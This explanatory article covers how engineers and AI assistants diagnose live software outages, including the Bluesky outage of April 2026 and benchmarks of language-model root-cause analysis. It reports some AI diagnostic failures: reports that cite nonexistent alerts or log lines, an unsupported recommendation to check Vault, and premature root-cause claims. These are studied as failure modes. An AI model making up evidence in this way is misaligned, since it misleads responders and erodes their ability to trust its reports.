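# How engineers and AI assistants diagnose live software outages together, and where it fails

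## What a live outage demands of the people who diagnose it

Large websites and apps run as collections of programs spread over many machines, and they break often enough that companies keep engineers on call. An incident, or outage, is a serious disruption of a running service that people must respond to at once. When one begins, an automatic alert (a "page") goes to the on-call engineer. Google expects its on-call engineers to be available to work on the live system within minutes. If the problem is large, the engineer calls in others. Everyone who works on the incident is called a responder. Many companies also appoint an incident commander, who coordinates the responders and leaves the diagnosis to them.

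Responders work from telemetry, the data that a system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers sampled over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are time-stamped lines that a program writes as it runs, often when something goes wrong. A trace records the path of a single request through the programs that handled it. Responders also use whatever evidence they can get from outside the system, including user complaints and their own attempts to reproduce the fault. The reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein writes in *Dear researchers*, a 2026 open letter, that companies sometimes check the public site Downdetector to find out whether their own customers are having trouble.

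### Restoring service before explaining the failure

Diagnosing a live outage resembles debugging, but Hochstein argues that the goals differ. A developer debugging a program wants to find the source of the problem and fix it permanently, while a responder wants to restore service as quickly as possible and can leave the full explanation for later. An action that restores service, whether or not anyone knows the cause, is called a mitigation.

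Because their goal has changed, responders need less proof before they act. If errors start ten minutes after a new version of a program is released, they will often restore the old version because of the timing alone. A developer at a desk would treat the same coincidence as a place to start looking. Responders also use what Hochstein calls therapeutic measures, which treat symptoms directly, such as adding servers or blocking one kind of traffic.

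But acting early is also risky. In 2017, SNAFUcatchers, a research consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, brought about 20 people together for a workshop, called STELLA, to examine three incidents in detail. The engineers there judged an intervention much riskier when they did not know the cause of the disruption, because a fix for one problem can create another. So responders accept weak evidence when a wrong action is most dangerous. No rule removes that conflict. How much risk is worth taking depends on how bad the outage is at that moment, which can change by the minute.

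### The Bluesky outage of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, the social network Bluesky went down intermittently for about half of its users over roughly eight hours. Four days later, Jim Calabro's *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (2026) gave an engineer's account of the failure. Hochstein's *Thoughts on the Bluesky public incident write-up* (2026) explained the networking behind it.

The fault was one missing line of code. Bluesky's "data plane", a program that fetches posts for the rest of the site, looks for each post in memcached, a fast in-memory store, and goes to the main database only if the post is not there. The week before, Bluesky had deployed a new internal service that asked the data plane for posts in batches. It sent fewer than three requests per second, so a graph of request volume would hardly have changed. But some batches held 15,000 to 20,000 posts, while a typical request asked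 for between 1 and 50. The missing line would have capped the number of lookups that one request could run at the same time, as the code did everywhere else in the data plane. Without it, a single request could start thousands of lookups at once, most of which needed a new connection to memcached.

Each such connection uses a port, and Hochstein counted 28,232 available ports on a default Linux installation. The data plane kept up to 1,000 idle connections for reuse and closed the rest. Linux holds the port of a closed connection for about a minute so that stray packets from the old connection cannot end up in a new one. A batch of 15,000 posts uses the 1,000 idle connections and opens 14,000 new ones, leaving 14,000 ports unavailable for the next minute. A second batch of the same size within that minute needs another 14,000 ports, which brings the total, including the idle pool, to 29,000,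 more than the machine has.

Ports were running short by Saturday, and the site limped along. On Monday something tipped it over (neither account establishes what), and the shortage set off a chain of further failures:

- The data plane wrote a log line for every failed call to memcached. It made a couple of million calls per second, so it was now attempting to write millions of log lines per second.
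- A thread that writes a log line has to wait for the write to finish. To keep other work moving, the runtime of the Go programming language started more threads, about 1,500 instead of the usual 150.
- The extra threads put pressure on memory. The runtime froze the whole program for long stretches to reclaim some, and requests stalled.
- From time to time the data plane exceeded its memory limit and the operating system killed it. On restarting, it needed fresh connections to memcached, but Linux was still holding the dead process's ports.

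Each crash therefore worsened the shortage that had led to it. The site would work for about half an hour, fail for a while, and come back.

Calabro had to trace this chain backwards from its symptoms. When the first page came on Saturday, a network problem looked likely, but the network monitoring was clear. Log lines containing the error "address already in use" also spiked, at times that matched the dips in traffic. Hochstein admits to first reading that message as a server trying to claim a port that another program already holds. Calabro recognised that it could also mean the client side had run out of ports. That provided the first link almost at once, but finding the cause still took until Wednesday. The shortage caused errors in every kind of cache, so nothing singled out post lookups. Only one data centre was in trouble, because the new service ran only there, but Bluesky had no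 per-client metrics that would have connected the two facts.

Calabro was also looking at network measurements that showed substantial packet loss between a cloud provider and Bluesky's data centre. This was a plausible cause, and Calabro posted on the status page that a third-party provider was to blame. The packet loss may well have been real, but it did not cause the outage, and Calabro later apologised for the mistake.

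The team ended the outage on Monday with a change that would look absurd in ordinary code. Linux has a separate supply of ports for each address, and a Linux machine can reach itself at any address that begins with 127. The engineers made the data plane pick one of about 16.5 million such addresses at random for each new connection to memcached. Calabro called the fix "insane" and reported that it worked. The oversized batches presumably kept arriving. Two days later the team found the missing cap, added it and removed the workaround.

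The team could mitigate the outage without knowing its cause, but someone had to know that ports were running out. Restarting a crashed program, a routine remedy, made this outage worse. Calabro's account mostly leaves out how the team got from the ports to the missing cap, which Hochstein regrets. The omission is typical of published write-ups only in that diagnosis tends to look shorter once the answer is known.

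### Anomaly response

Diagnosing a live outage is a form of anomaly response, the linked work of noticing, explaining and countering a fault in a process that keeps running and changing. David Woods of Ohio State University has studied such work in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power since long before web companies existed. In *Translations Between Domains*, the web engineer John Allspaw introduced colleagues to the description of anomaly response that Woods and Erik Hollnagel published in 2006. According to Woods and Hollnagel, people protect the process from further harm, which the two call "safing", while they search for the source of the disturbance so that they can correct it. Anaesthetists do both during surgery, as do pilots when a system is failing in flight.

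In *Hard Problems We Handle in Incidents*, Allspaw (2021) showed reliability engineers a diagram of how people respond to faults, taken from a 1991 NASA memorandum by Malin, Schreckenghost and Woods. In the diagram, people recognise unexpected or abnormal behaviour, search for an explanation, act on the best one they have, watch whether the action worked, and plan again. Meanwhile, they also work to put the system in a safe state, which is called safing. They can take the first action before they finish the diagnosis.

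Responders diagnose an outage by abduction, or inference to the best explanation. They start with the symptoms and propose a cause that would account for them, knowing that several might. Keinath and Krems, who study diagnostic reasoning, describe a person fitting evidence piece by piece into a single model of the situation. When a new piece contradicts the model, the person has to find another explanation or reinterpret something already explained. Sensemaking is the work of fitting evidence to an explanation and revising the explanation when the fit is poor. Calabro did this on Saturday, when network monitoring showed no sign of the suspected network fault and the logs pointed to a better explanation.

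Fixation means holding on to an assessment despite available evidence against it. A wrong first guess does not count as fixation. From what Calabro reports, neither does the mistaken status update at Bluesky, because it is unclear how long anybody believed it. *Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) describes a closely related problem called "cognitive lockup", from experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people busy with one fault would not act on another.

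Abduction is harder in a live incident than it is for a mechanic with a car on the lift, because the evidence keeps changing. *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) explains why. A fault spreads disturbances through connected parts, and each disturbance produces new data and new alarms. The responders have more to monitor, more hypotheses to weigh and more people to inform, just when they have the least attention to spare. Their own interventions then change the data again, so they have to separate the effects of the fault from the effects of the fix. At Bluesky, a responder who looked at the ports just after a restart would have seen the original shortage mixed with the after-effects of the last crash.

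People diagnosing a fault can also intervene to gather evidence. Woods and Patterson describe a space shuttle launch during which controllers noticed that one of the auxiliary power units was losing hydraulic fluid. A quick calculation showed that the leak was below the limit for aborting, so the flight continued. To learn more about the leak, the team then changed the order in which it would shut down the units. It had to decide on the change, revise the plan, tell the astronauts, and later hold a series of meetings with the engineers who had designed the units.

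Such a group depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that its members share and know they share. Shuttle controllers kept much of theirs up to date by overhearing one another on open voice channels. When common ground is missing, one responder may undo a change that another is relying on.

The longer a disturbance lasts, the more responders shift from explaining it to containing it. In one of the three STELLA cases, an automatic update was installing a broken version of the web server Apache across several hundred machines, in stages ten minutes apart. The site still worked, but on fewer and fewer machines, and the responders asked how many they could safely lose while they diagnosed the problem. At the extreme, an organisation suspends the diagnosis and moves everything to a backup site, a move that may be impossible to reverse. The SNAFUcatchers suspect that some decisions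 that look rash afterwards were attempts to avoid having to do this.

Woods's model is a description based on watching experts at work, and it does not predict how long a diagnosis will take or who will get it wrong. In *How the cockpit manages anomalies*, Carim, Saurin and Dekker point out that only a few studies have applied the model even in aviation, and they reworked three of its five components. Research on internet outages is scarcer still. Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, found little research on how engineers reason through them. In the model's favour, engineers recognise their own incidents in it, and the Bluesky outage fits it readily.

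### Why nobody understands the whole system

Calabro describes not noticing that the new service had gone out the week before. This is normal at a company of any size, because different teams own different programs and change them all the time. Each team needs to know only its own part, which makes the work manageable on ordinary days. But an incident tends to involve a bad interaction between parts, which falls outside what any one team knows. Woods generalizes this in a "theorem" that the accuracy of any one agent's model of a system falls rapidly as the system grows more complex. The theorem is a summary of what people keep finding out in incidents, not a mathematically proven result. According to the SNAFUcatchers, a common reaction in incidents was some version of "I didn't know that it worked this way."

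Richard Cook, a physician who studied how complex systems fail, worked with Woods on a diagram that the STELLA report uses throughout. A horizontal line separates the programs, databases and machines below it from the people above it, who each have a somewhat different mental model of what lies below. The line represents the screens, keyboards and on-screen tools that are the people's only point of contact with the system. An engineer therefore has to infer from a graph that a database is slow, using a mental model that is incomplete and probably out of date.

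The tools that engineers use to observe a system run on the same machinery as everything else, so they can fail along with it. In the Apache case, the responders lost some of their monitoring because it also depended on Apache. In another STELLA case, a system was starting up extremely slowly, and even listing the files in a directory took minutes. The engineers examined the main server, found nothing unusual, and considered a downstream cause only late in the response. The fault was in Logstash, a downstream log-processing program that had almost stopped accepting messages. The company had also installed an audit tool that recorded every command an operator typed, and it waited for the blocked logging system each time, which slowed the commands that the engineers used to investigate the fault.

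In the third case, a service that builds and tests software had seized up, and the team came to suspect the outside company that hosted its message queue. The console showed the queue as healthy, and the company assured the team that the queue was not the problem. The team moved to a new queue anyway, and the service recovered. As far as anyone can tell, this team was right about its provider, while Bluesky's team had blamed a provider on reasonable evidence and been wrong. The teams could not have distinguished the two situations in advance from what was on their screens.

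Marisa Grayson (2019), in *Approaching Overload*, found similar difficulties in the chat logs of four real incidents. Effects appeared far from their sources, the available displays showed the connection poorly, and the responders had to repair gaps in their mental models while they worked. Both collections are small, and the companies supplied the cases. The engineers had also handled the STELLA cases successfully. The two collections are good evidence that these difficulties occur, but little evidence of how often.

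One remedy is to know how the system normally behaves. In the O'Reilly interview *Richard Cook and David Woods on successful anomaly response*, Woods recalls that NASA's mission control in its best years treated every discrepancy as an anomaly until somebody had shown otherwise. He says teams that dismiss small discrepancies react too late. This approach is hard to apply to software. A large service always produces some errors, as Hochstein points out, so an error that turns up during an incident may have nothing to do with it. It was reasonable for Bluesky to investigate its packet loss, as mission control would have done, but premature to announce it as the cause.

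### Where AI assistants come in

An AI assistant here is a language model with tools for querying telemetry and code, which it uses to propose causes and suggest fixes. Vendors call it an "AI SRE", after site reliability engineer, a common job title among responders. It is hard to establish how many teams rely on one in late 2026. Hochstein, a practitioner, reported in the middle of the year that new vendors kept appearing but that adoption lagged behind that of AI coding tools, and found the diagnoses hit-and-miss. Vendors' own figures mostly measure interest. In a survey by Grafana Labs (2026), which sells monitoring software, 91% of respondents saw value in AI that helps to find root causes and 77% saw value in letting AI act on its own, while 15% did not yet trust it to. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the company NeuBird launched an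 agent in December 2026 that is meant to act as incident commander. The report came from a trade conference where the outlet's video arm was a paid media partner. None of these figures shows in what share of incidents responders consult an AI assistant.

Responders must reconcile an assistant's diagnosis with the other signals, and Hochstein finds it hard to tell from the output how far to trust it. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than the evidence supports, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the machine does not report. If an assistant at Bluesky had identified the packet loss as the cause, the team would have shown automation bias by dropping the port errors for that reason, or by not checking for recent deployments because the assistant hadn't mentioned any.

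The nuclear industry tried to automate diagnosis in the early 1980s but gave up because the systems added to the excess of data operators already faced. Later expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, worked out a diagnosis on their own and explained it at the end. Woods and Patterson describe how operators of live processes ignored these explanations, which arrived while they were busy with other tasks, had no connection to the displays in front of them, and took extra work to check. A language model can answer follow-up questions and examine new data, which those programs mostly could not, so their failure doesn't show that today's assistants will fail too. But even a correct diagnosis takes time to read and check, and it tends to arrive when responders have the least time to do so.

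## What an AI assistant can diagnose on its own

To measure how often an assistant finds the cause of an outage without help, researchers give a language model the telemetry from a past or deliberately caused failure and compare its answer with the known cause. Two such tests use curated failures. In autumn 2026, the best models ranked the faulty component first in at least three-quarters of the cases in one test. The top score was 56% in the other, which penalises wrong suspects.

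### One investigation from alert to report

Kubernetes is widely used software that runs programs on a cluster of machines, called nodes, and replaces copies that fail. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) describe a Kubernetes assistant that they built with an unnamed company around the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They evaluated it by breaking a test cluster in ten ways. In one case, a node stopped reporting that it was healthy.

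The monitoring system posted an alert to an incident channel in Slack, a chat program, and ARGUS picked it up from there. Before the model runs any query, ARGUS searches three stores of background knowledge:

- Runbooks, which are written procedures for common alerts. ARGUS picks up to three by matching keywords.
- Write-ups of past incidents. ARGUS compares their wording with the alert and adds up to three that are similar enough.
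- Context files, which explain a subsystem, including how it looks when it is healthy.

If a search finds nothing, the prompt includes the words "none available" so that the model does not fill the gap with a guess.

The model then chooses a query, reads the result, and either queries again or writes its report. It can read metrics, logs, message queues and the state of the cluster, but it has no permission to change anything. In the node test, it made 11 queries. The cluster refused four queries about the node itself because the assistant lacked access. The model turned to the cluster's event records and to metrics from the program that manages each node. Together these showed that the node's heartbeat, the regular signal that it is running, had stopped.

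ARGUS limits the number of queries and rejects premature reports. If a program keeps crashing, for instance, the model must look at both the program's state and its logs before reporting. Otherwise, ARGUS returns a list of what is missing and the model has to continue.

The finished report appears as a reply to the alert. It gives the cause, the evidence with its sources, suggested fixes, a list of failed queries and a confidence label. An earlier version based the label on the model's own estimate of its confidence, which varied between runs of the same test. The developers replaced that estimate with a rule that counts how many queries succeeded and how many of the background stores had a match. The node test was rated "High", with 7 of 11 queries successful and matches in all three stores.

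A rule of this kind measures how well the assistant could search for evidence, not whether its diagnosis is right. In another of the ten tests, all 20 queries succeeded and all three stores matched, so the rule gives the top label, "Very High", but the assistant's report got the worst marks of the ten. The graders judged the cause it gave only partly right, and the assistant told engineers to check the connection to a program called Vault, which appeared nowhere in the evidence.

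ARGUS named the right cause in all ten tests, and eight of its answers were precise enough for full marks. In three of the tests, different faults set off the same alert, and the model told them apart by reading the settings and recent events. This is a good result, but the tests covered only ten faults, which the developers chose themselves at one company, so they show only that the approach can work.

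### What runbooks, incident history and code add

Much of what a responder needs to know is in old tickets and in the heads of senior engineers. In *SuperDRI*, Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues at Microsoft describe an assistant for the company's cloud databases that learns from the tickets. They argue that written troubleshooting guides take a lot of work to maintain, go out of date quickly and miss rare faults. So they had language models read more than 1,300 incident records from one year and extract the problems, what the engineers did about them, and what worked. The resulting map has over 10,000 entries, with links that record which problems cause others, which actions resolve them, and which action usually comes next. Between 80% and 90% of the recorded actions are diagnostic queries.

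When a new incident arrives, SuperDRI retrieves the part of the map that resembles it, and a planner picks the most promising actions. A second component rewrites the old queries for the affected region, time window and database, and runs them. If a query fails or returns nothing, the component corrects it and tries again. It then passes on a summary of the findings, and the loop repeats. If none of the retrieved actions fits, SuperDRI searches a different part of the map. Engineers can add to the map, and later runs use their additions. The queries are read-only and run with the permissions of the engineer who asked.

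Incident history therefore gives the model queries that have worked before and some idea of what an experienced colleague would try next. Zhu and colleagues tested SuperDRI on 61 incidents kept out of the map. It reached a mitigation in over 90% of them, and on average 2.39 of its actions per incident matched those of the experts. If these were closed tickets, as they appear to have been, "reached" means only that the run ended in a proposed mitigation, and no database recovered because of it. The figure also comes from Microsoft's own four-page demonstration paper. Still, Microsoft uses the system in production, unlike most research prototypes.

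Past incidents can also mislead an assistant when a new outage looks like an earlier one but has a different cause. Alerts for unrelated Kubernetes faults share much of their vocabulary, and Senja and colleagues set a strict similarity threshold because a single false match could misdirect the whole investigation.

Runbooks and similar background seem to help most with unfamiliar problems. In one ARGUS test, on drift between copies of a message store, the only matching background was a context file on that subsystem, and the engineers who read the report credited the file with the quality of the diagnosis. But procedures harm diagnosis when the model cannot depart from them. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, examined an assistant that can only choose among the steps of its built-in procedures. If the matching procedure has no step for reading logs, the model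 never sees them, even if they contain the answer.

There is less evidence on access to code. ARGUS can connect to a code repository, but its developers left that switched off in their tests. Such access could matter in outages like Bluesky's. An assistant with only telemetry might have found that ports were running out, but the missing cap was in the code, and the new service's release the week before was in the deployment history. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) documents a similar gap for models that work from the text of incident reports. In one case, file uploads were failing because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, but the model gave the cause as a generic "backend service, API, or database".

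### Reading graphs: models against engineers

*ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) has a human baseline but tests only one part of diagnosis, reading metrics. It has 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 sets of graphs from 63 real incidents at the monitoring company Datadog. The easiest questions are about whether a graph contains an anomaly. Harder ones cover when the anomaly began, its size or its type, and the hardest cover whether anomalies in two graphs are related and which came first. A language model drafted the questions using the engineers' chat from the incident, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

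GPT-5 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 61.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 58.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 54.8%. An experimental model that Datadog trained for the task scored 63.9%. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 45.1%. Two domain experts from Datadog averaged 72.7%, and two researchers without that expertise averaged 69.7%. All of these models are from early 2026 or before, so the scores are already somewhat dated.

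The gap between GPT-5 and the experts is about four points when both are scored on the same questions. The often-quoted ten-point gap compares GPT-5's score on the whole test with the experts' score on a random quarter of it, 188 questions. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-5 got 58 of those 188 wrong, a score of about 69%. Because there were only two experts, the gap could easily be smaller or larger.

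The experts misread fine details or instructions, perhaps because the task was tedious, while the models lacked domain knowledge and sometimes invented answers that did not fit the data. Xie and colleagues calculate that an expert and a model together would reach 87.2% if a perfect judge always picked the right answer when either had it. With the same judge, a second engineer would have helped just as much as the model, since the paper's counts show that at least one of the two experts was right on 165 of the 188 questions, or 87.8%. During an outage there is no perfect judge, so the responder has to decide which answer to believe.

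### Finding the cause: the scores of autumn 2026

The most informative recent test of whole diagnoses is RCAtlas, which Bi and colleagues assembled in 2026 from eight public collections. It has 90 cases, nearly all with one root cause. A method receives the period of the incident, an earlier period when the system was healthy, a list of all components, and the telemetry, then ranks up to five suspects. The main score is the share of cases in which the first suspect is right. Random guessing would score 5.5%.

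Bi and colleagues tested whether a model does better when it follows a designed procedure or when it chooses its own steps. They ran three simple harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the data and runs the queries it writes. The first made a single call with a prepared package of evidence, the second let the model write database queries in a loop, and the third was OpenAI's coding tool Codex, in which the model writes its own analysis programs. On three mid-tier models, the simple harnesses averaged 65% to 77%. Five published assistants with designed procedures scored 16% to 53%, and statistical methods without a language model scored 6% to 39%.

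The simple harnesses scored between 74% and 87% with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and the mid-tier DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The stronger models' main advantage was that they solved the same case more consistently across repeated attempts. Having a model reason for longer changed accuracy by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long, so it isn't worthwhile during an outage.

In one incident at an online shop, GPT-6 Luna, one of the mid-tier models, named the inventory service after a single call. The shopping-cart program had logged "inventory call failed", with a refused connection as the reason, 43 times before the incident and 609 times during it. Successful stock checks fell from 3,205 to none. An assistant whose procedure skips the logs would have missed the most direct evidence.

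Models score much lower on a second test, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which gives them a snapshot of a failed Kubernetes system in each of 59 tasks. In one task, users cannot reach the front page of an online shop. The alerts show when the problem occurred, the traces and logs narrow it to traffic at the front end, and the configuration files contain the cause, a network rule that blocks that traffic. A model that misses any true cause scores zero for the attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the causes it named that are correct, so naming the network rule and one wrong cause earns 50%.

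Claude Opus 4.7 led the ITBench-AA benchmark in May 2026 with 47%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. At the end of November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps of any model, about 13 per task, and was not in the top three. Longer investigations did not bring higher scores in May either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, because models that investigated longer tended to list symptoms as causes.

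Much of the gap between 56% and 87% probably comes from the scoring. RCAtlas does not penalize wrong suspects further down the list, while ITBench-AA deducts points for each one. A responder would care about both results, since each extra suspect takes time to rule out. Neither test includes engineers working on the same cases, so they don't show whether a model diagnoses better or worse than the person it assists.

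Older scores are useful mainly as history, and those from 2025 understate what these assistants can do now. In the original *ITBench*, from 2025, agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios, though under different rules. In OpenRCA, another widely used collection, models must identify the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of the OpenRCA cases.

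### How the diagnoses go wrong

A score doesn't show what kinds of mistakes to expect. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six freely downloadable models through 48,000 simulated diagnoses on two demonstration systems. The models were weak by present standards, and the best gave the right component and type of fault within three guesses in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other. The researchers defined 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the runs, where it found an average of about five per run. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did a similar analysis of 5,000 investigations by the newer models Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found much the same sorts of errors.

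**Wrong causal direction.** A fault in one service makes others misbehave, often more visibly, and models blame the service that shows the symptom. They also mistake a later event for the cause of an earlier one. Lu and colleagues reconstructed the route each fault took and found that models were better at listing the affected services than at working out which had affected which, even when they had named the right source. Accuracy fell as the route got longer. More data can make this worse. In experiments by Riddell and colleagues, leaving out traces usually improved the diagnosis, because models given traces concentrated on which program had called which and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine.

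**Early stopping.** In one investigation that Lu and colleagues describe, the model reached the faulty service at step 37 but left without checking its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed the service that showed it. Other runs repeated shallow queries or drifted to unrelated services. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports agents that confirmed the network was fine but didn't go on to check the routing or configuration, the next likely places to look.

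**Invented evidence.** Some reports cite alerts or log lines that do not exist, or treat a result the model made up as real. *CloudIR-Bench* links plausible but invented causes to reports that contain little evidence.

An AI assistant can miss a cause that lies in a system it can't access. In a real incident at the company that tested ARGUS, the assistant correctly reported that the cluster could not download a program's image, the package the program starts from. A clean-up rule in the company's Amazon cloud account had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to that account. Nothing in the report showed that it was incomplete, so this may be the hardest error for a responder to catch. All seven failed queries in the ARGUS tests also resulted from access problems, not mistakes in reasoning.

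Four reasoning failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: settling on one hypothesis too soon, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to drop a claim that later evidence contradicted. The last would count as fixation in a person. When one of these failures was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower. This is a correlation, though, and difficult cases may well produce both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

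A model can also reach a correct diagnosis through faulty reasoning. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), cited by Lu and colleagues, found that agents named a correct faulty service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from the fault to the symptom only 61.5% of the time. *Cloud-OpsBench* includes investigations that identified the right component and cause but scored zero for the evidence they collected. A benchmark counts such an answer as a success, but a responder who checks the reasons will find that they don't hold up and may reasonably reject a correct diagnosis.

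Some of these errors look fixable. Lu and colleagues added two checks to existing assistants, one that ties claims to evidence and one that verifies the diagnosis, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the set-up. They also found that the mix of errors depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself. A newer model inside the same product should therefore make fewer mistakes, but probably of similar kinds.

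### Why a packaged case differs from a live outage

Researchers need a case with a known answer to score a diagnosis, so they have good reason to discard messy cases. For RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and found 348 eligible. They excluded cases with several faults, incomplete data, or a culprit that does not appear in the telemetry. The two most common reasons for exclusion were that the system had not been healthy beforehand (69 cases) and that neither a model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault (56). The Bluesky outage would probably have failed this screening because the site was already having problems before it went down and no per-client metrics pointed to the new service.

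Most of these differences make the scores too high. The model starts with the time of the incident, a healthy period for comparison and a complete list of suspects, which responders have to work out for themselves. Riddell and colleagues also supplied ready-made alerts and a hand-built map of the services. The files also stay the same while the model reads them. Nobody restarts a server, no second failure begins, and the monitoring stays up, whereas in the Apache case it went down with the rest of the system. Sometimes the way a benchmark presents a failure influences the answer. OpenRCA places each failure in a 30-minute window, and *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) found that an agent's guesses about when a failure began were anchored to the window's edges.

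Other differences lower the scores. The same paper notes that OpenRCA comes without documentation of the systems, whereas a company can give its assistant runbooks, code and years of tickets. A model working on stored files cannot run a new test or ask the engineer who made yesterday's change. ITBench-AA also counts it as an error if a model names the tool that the testers used to inject the fault, even though that tool did cause the failure.

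The published scores probably overstate how well assistants diagnose the outages that matter most, which are unfamiliar and involve several teams. The scores may be too low for routine faults at companies with good records. Nobody has measured either effect directly.

Replaying a company's own past incidents, as Microsoft seems to have done, makes the faults more realistic. But Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* that replays still have the benefit of hindsight. Under their grading of evidence, only a controlled comparison in live operation that measures both recovery and side effects establishes that a system improves outcomes. Of the 22 language-model systems they reviewed, 14 only advise, six investigate but can't change anything, and two can act on the running service. Neither of those two had been through such a comparison.

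Even when an average is fair, the method with the best average may not be the best one for a particular company. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) chose between diagnostic methods by their results on every system except one, then checked the choice on the system left out. This picked the worse method on up to 5 of 11 systems. The largest loss was 24.8 percentage points of accuracy, on a demonstration shop that sells socks.

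## The first minutes: gathering evidence and framing the problem

When a page goes out at night, several minutes can pass before the on-call engineer is at a keyboard and thinking clearly. An assistant can collect evidence in that time. Alex Palcuie works on reliability at Anthropic, where the language model Claude helps to investigate its own outages. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie recommended starting with three requests.

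### What to ask for first

An alert comes from a query, such as one for the share of requests that failed in the last five minutes. The responder gives the assistant that query and asks it to break the result down by region and status code, and to compare it with the same hours last week. Each result makes some explanations less likely. If the errors come from a single region, the responder can set aside faults that all regions share and look for what is different there. A status code is the three-digit number that a web server returns with each response. A 500 means a program failed unexpectedly, a 504 means one server timed out waiting for another, and a 429 means a client sent more requests than it was allowed. Last week's figures show whether the error rate is unusual. A breakdown by customer is also useful, but only if the telemetry records who sent each request, which Bluesky's did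 not do.

These counts show where the failures cluster. To see what happens to a request on its way through the system, the assistant follows one failed request through every service. Large companies keep logs in many places and formats, but an identifier that travels with the request links them. Palcuie used to open a separate window for each service and now has Claude assemble the timeline. In one example from the talk, the API, the program that receives customers' requests, had returned the error. The timeline showed the request bouncing between three servers behind the API until a ten-second limit ran out, so the delay was in the back end.

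Engineers can use a trace to rule out services that the request never reached or that responded promptly, but only for that request, so it makes sense to trace several failed requests and one successful one. A trace also doesn't show when two programs are competing for memory on the same machine. The models tested by Riddell and colleagues missed this kind of connection.

The responder also needs a list of what changed in the time window: new program versions, configuration, scheduled jobs, and feature flags, which switch parts of a program on or off. Anthropic keeps a curated record of major changes for this purpose, and Claude can read the code behind each one. A change made just before the first errors is only a possible cause. Palcuie describes having to stop Claude from announcing a root cause when it has found three possible ones.

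An empty list of recent changes does not rule out a change as the cause. Bluesky had deployed the harmful service the week before its outage, so a list that covered only the day of the outage would not have included it. A record of the company's own changes also doesn't show changes in what customers send.

### From server errors to 4,000 accounts

In Palcuie's most striking case, the change was in customers' behaviour. On 31 December 2025, with few staff at work, Anthropic's servers began returning more 500 errors for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Palcuie used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, to ask Claude to investigate. Claude had two background files. One, written by Palcuie, described the path of a request through Anthropic's systems. The other, used across the company, explained the main tables in its data warehouse and how to find out more.

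Claude queried the last hour of errors and within seconds traced them to an unhandled exception in the image-processing code. It found the faulty code and checked its history. The code had been live for weeks, but nobody had triggered the fault until that night. Claude then read some of the failing requests. One contained exactly 22 images and a PDF, and others showed that the fault occurred at 22 images.

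Claude next looked up the senders. About 200 accounts were sending exactly 22 images each, and all had started that night at about the same time. A search for accounts opened in the same period found roughly 4,000, with email addresses from one provider that followed one template. The other 3,800 had been idle since 28 December. Someone had opened the accounts at nine a minute, and Palcuie suspected they had chosen that rate to stay under a limit. Claude advised, "stop looking at the 500s, this is fraud".

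Palcuie would have treated the exception as a bug for the API team and would not have paged the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. That diagnosis would have been correct but incomplete. The bug was real, and an honest customer with 22 images could presumably have hit it, but reporting only the bug would have left thousands of suspicious accounts in place. Any engineer with access to the data could have looked up who was sending the requests, but there was little reason to once an ordinary bug explained the errors.

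### A diagnosis already on the ticket

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a program used by the team that makes Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. The program watches the ticket queue and starts an AI agent for each new ticket, without waiting for an engineer to ask. The agent has an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that matches the alarm, which keeps instructions for other alarms out of its prompt. Almost all of its tool calls (96.9%) only read data.

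At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off for falling availability in one of the models behind Kiro. Responses were stalling partway through. The agent measured the problem, classified it, tested competing explanations and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. It reported that customers were affected and that the cause was either a production bug or capacity scaling. The brief linked each claim to the query behind it and ended with a recommended action.

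The on-call engineer answered with one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". These are responses to different problems, so the brief had narrowed the search to two causes but left the engineer to choose between them using evidence the agent had gathered.

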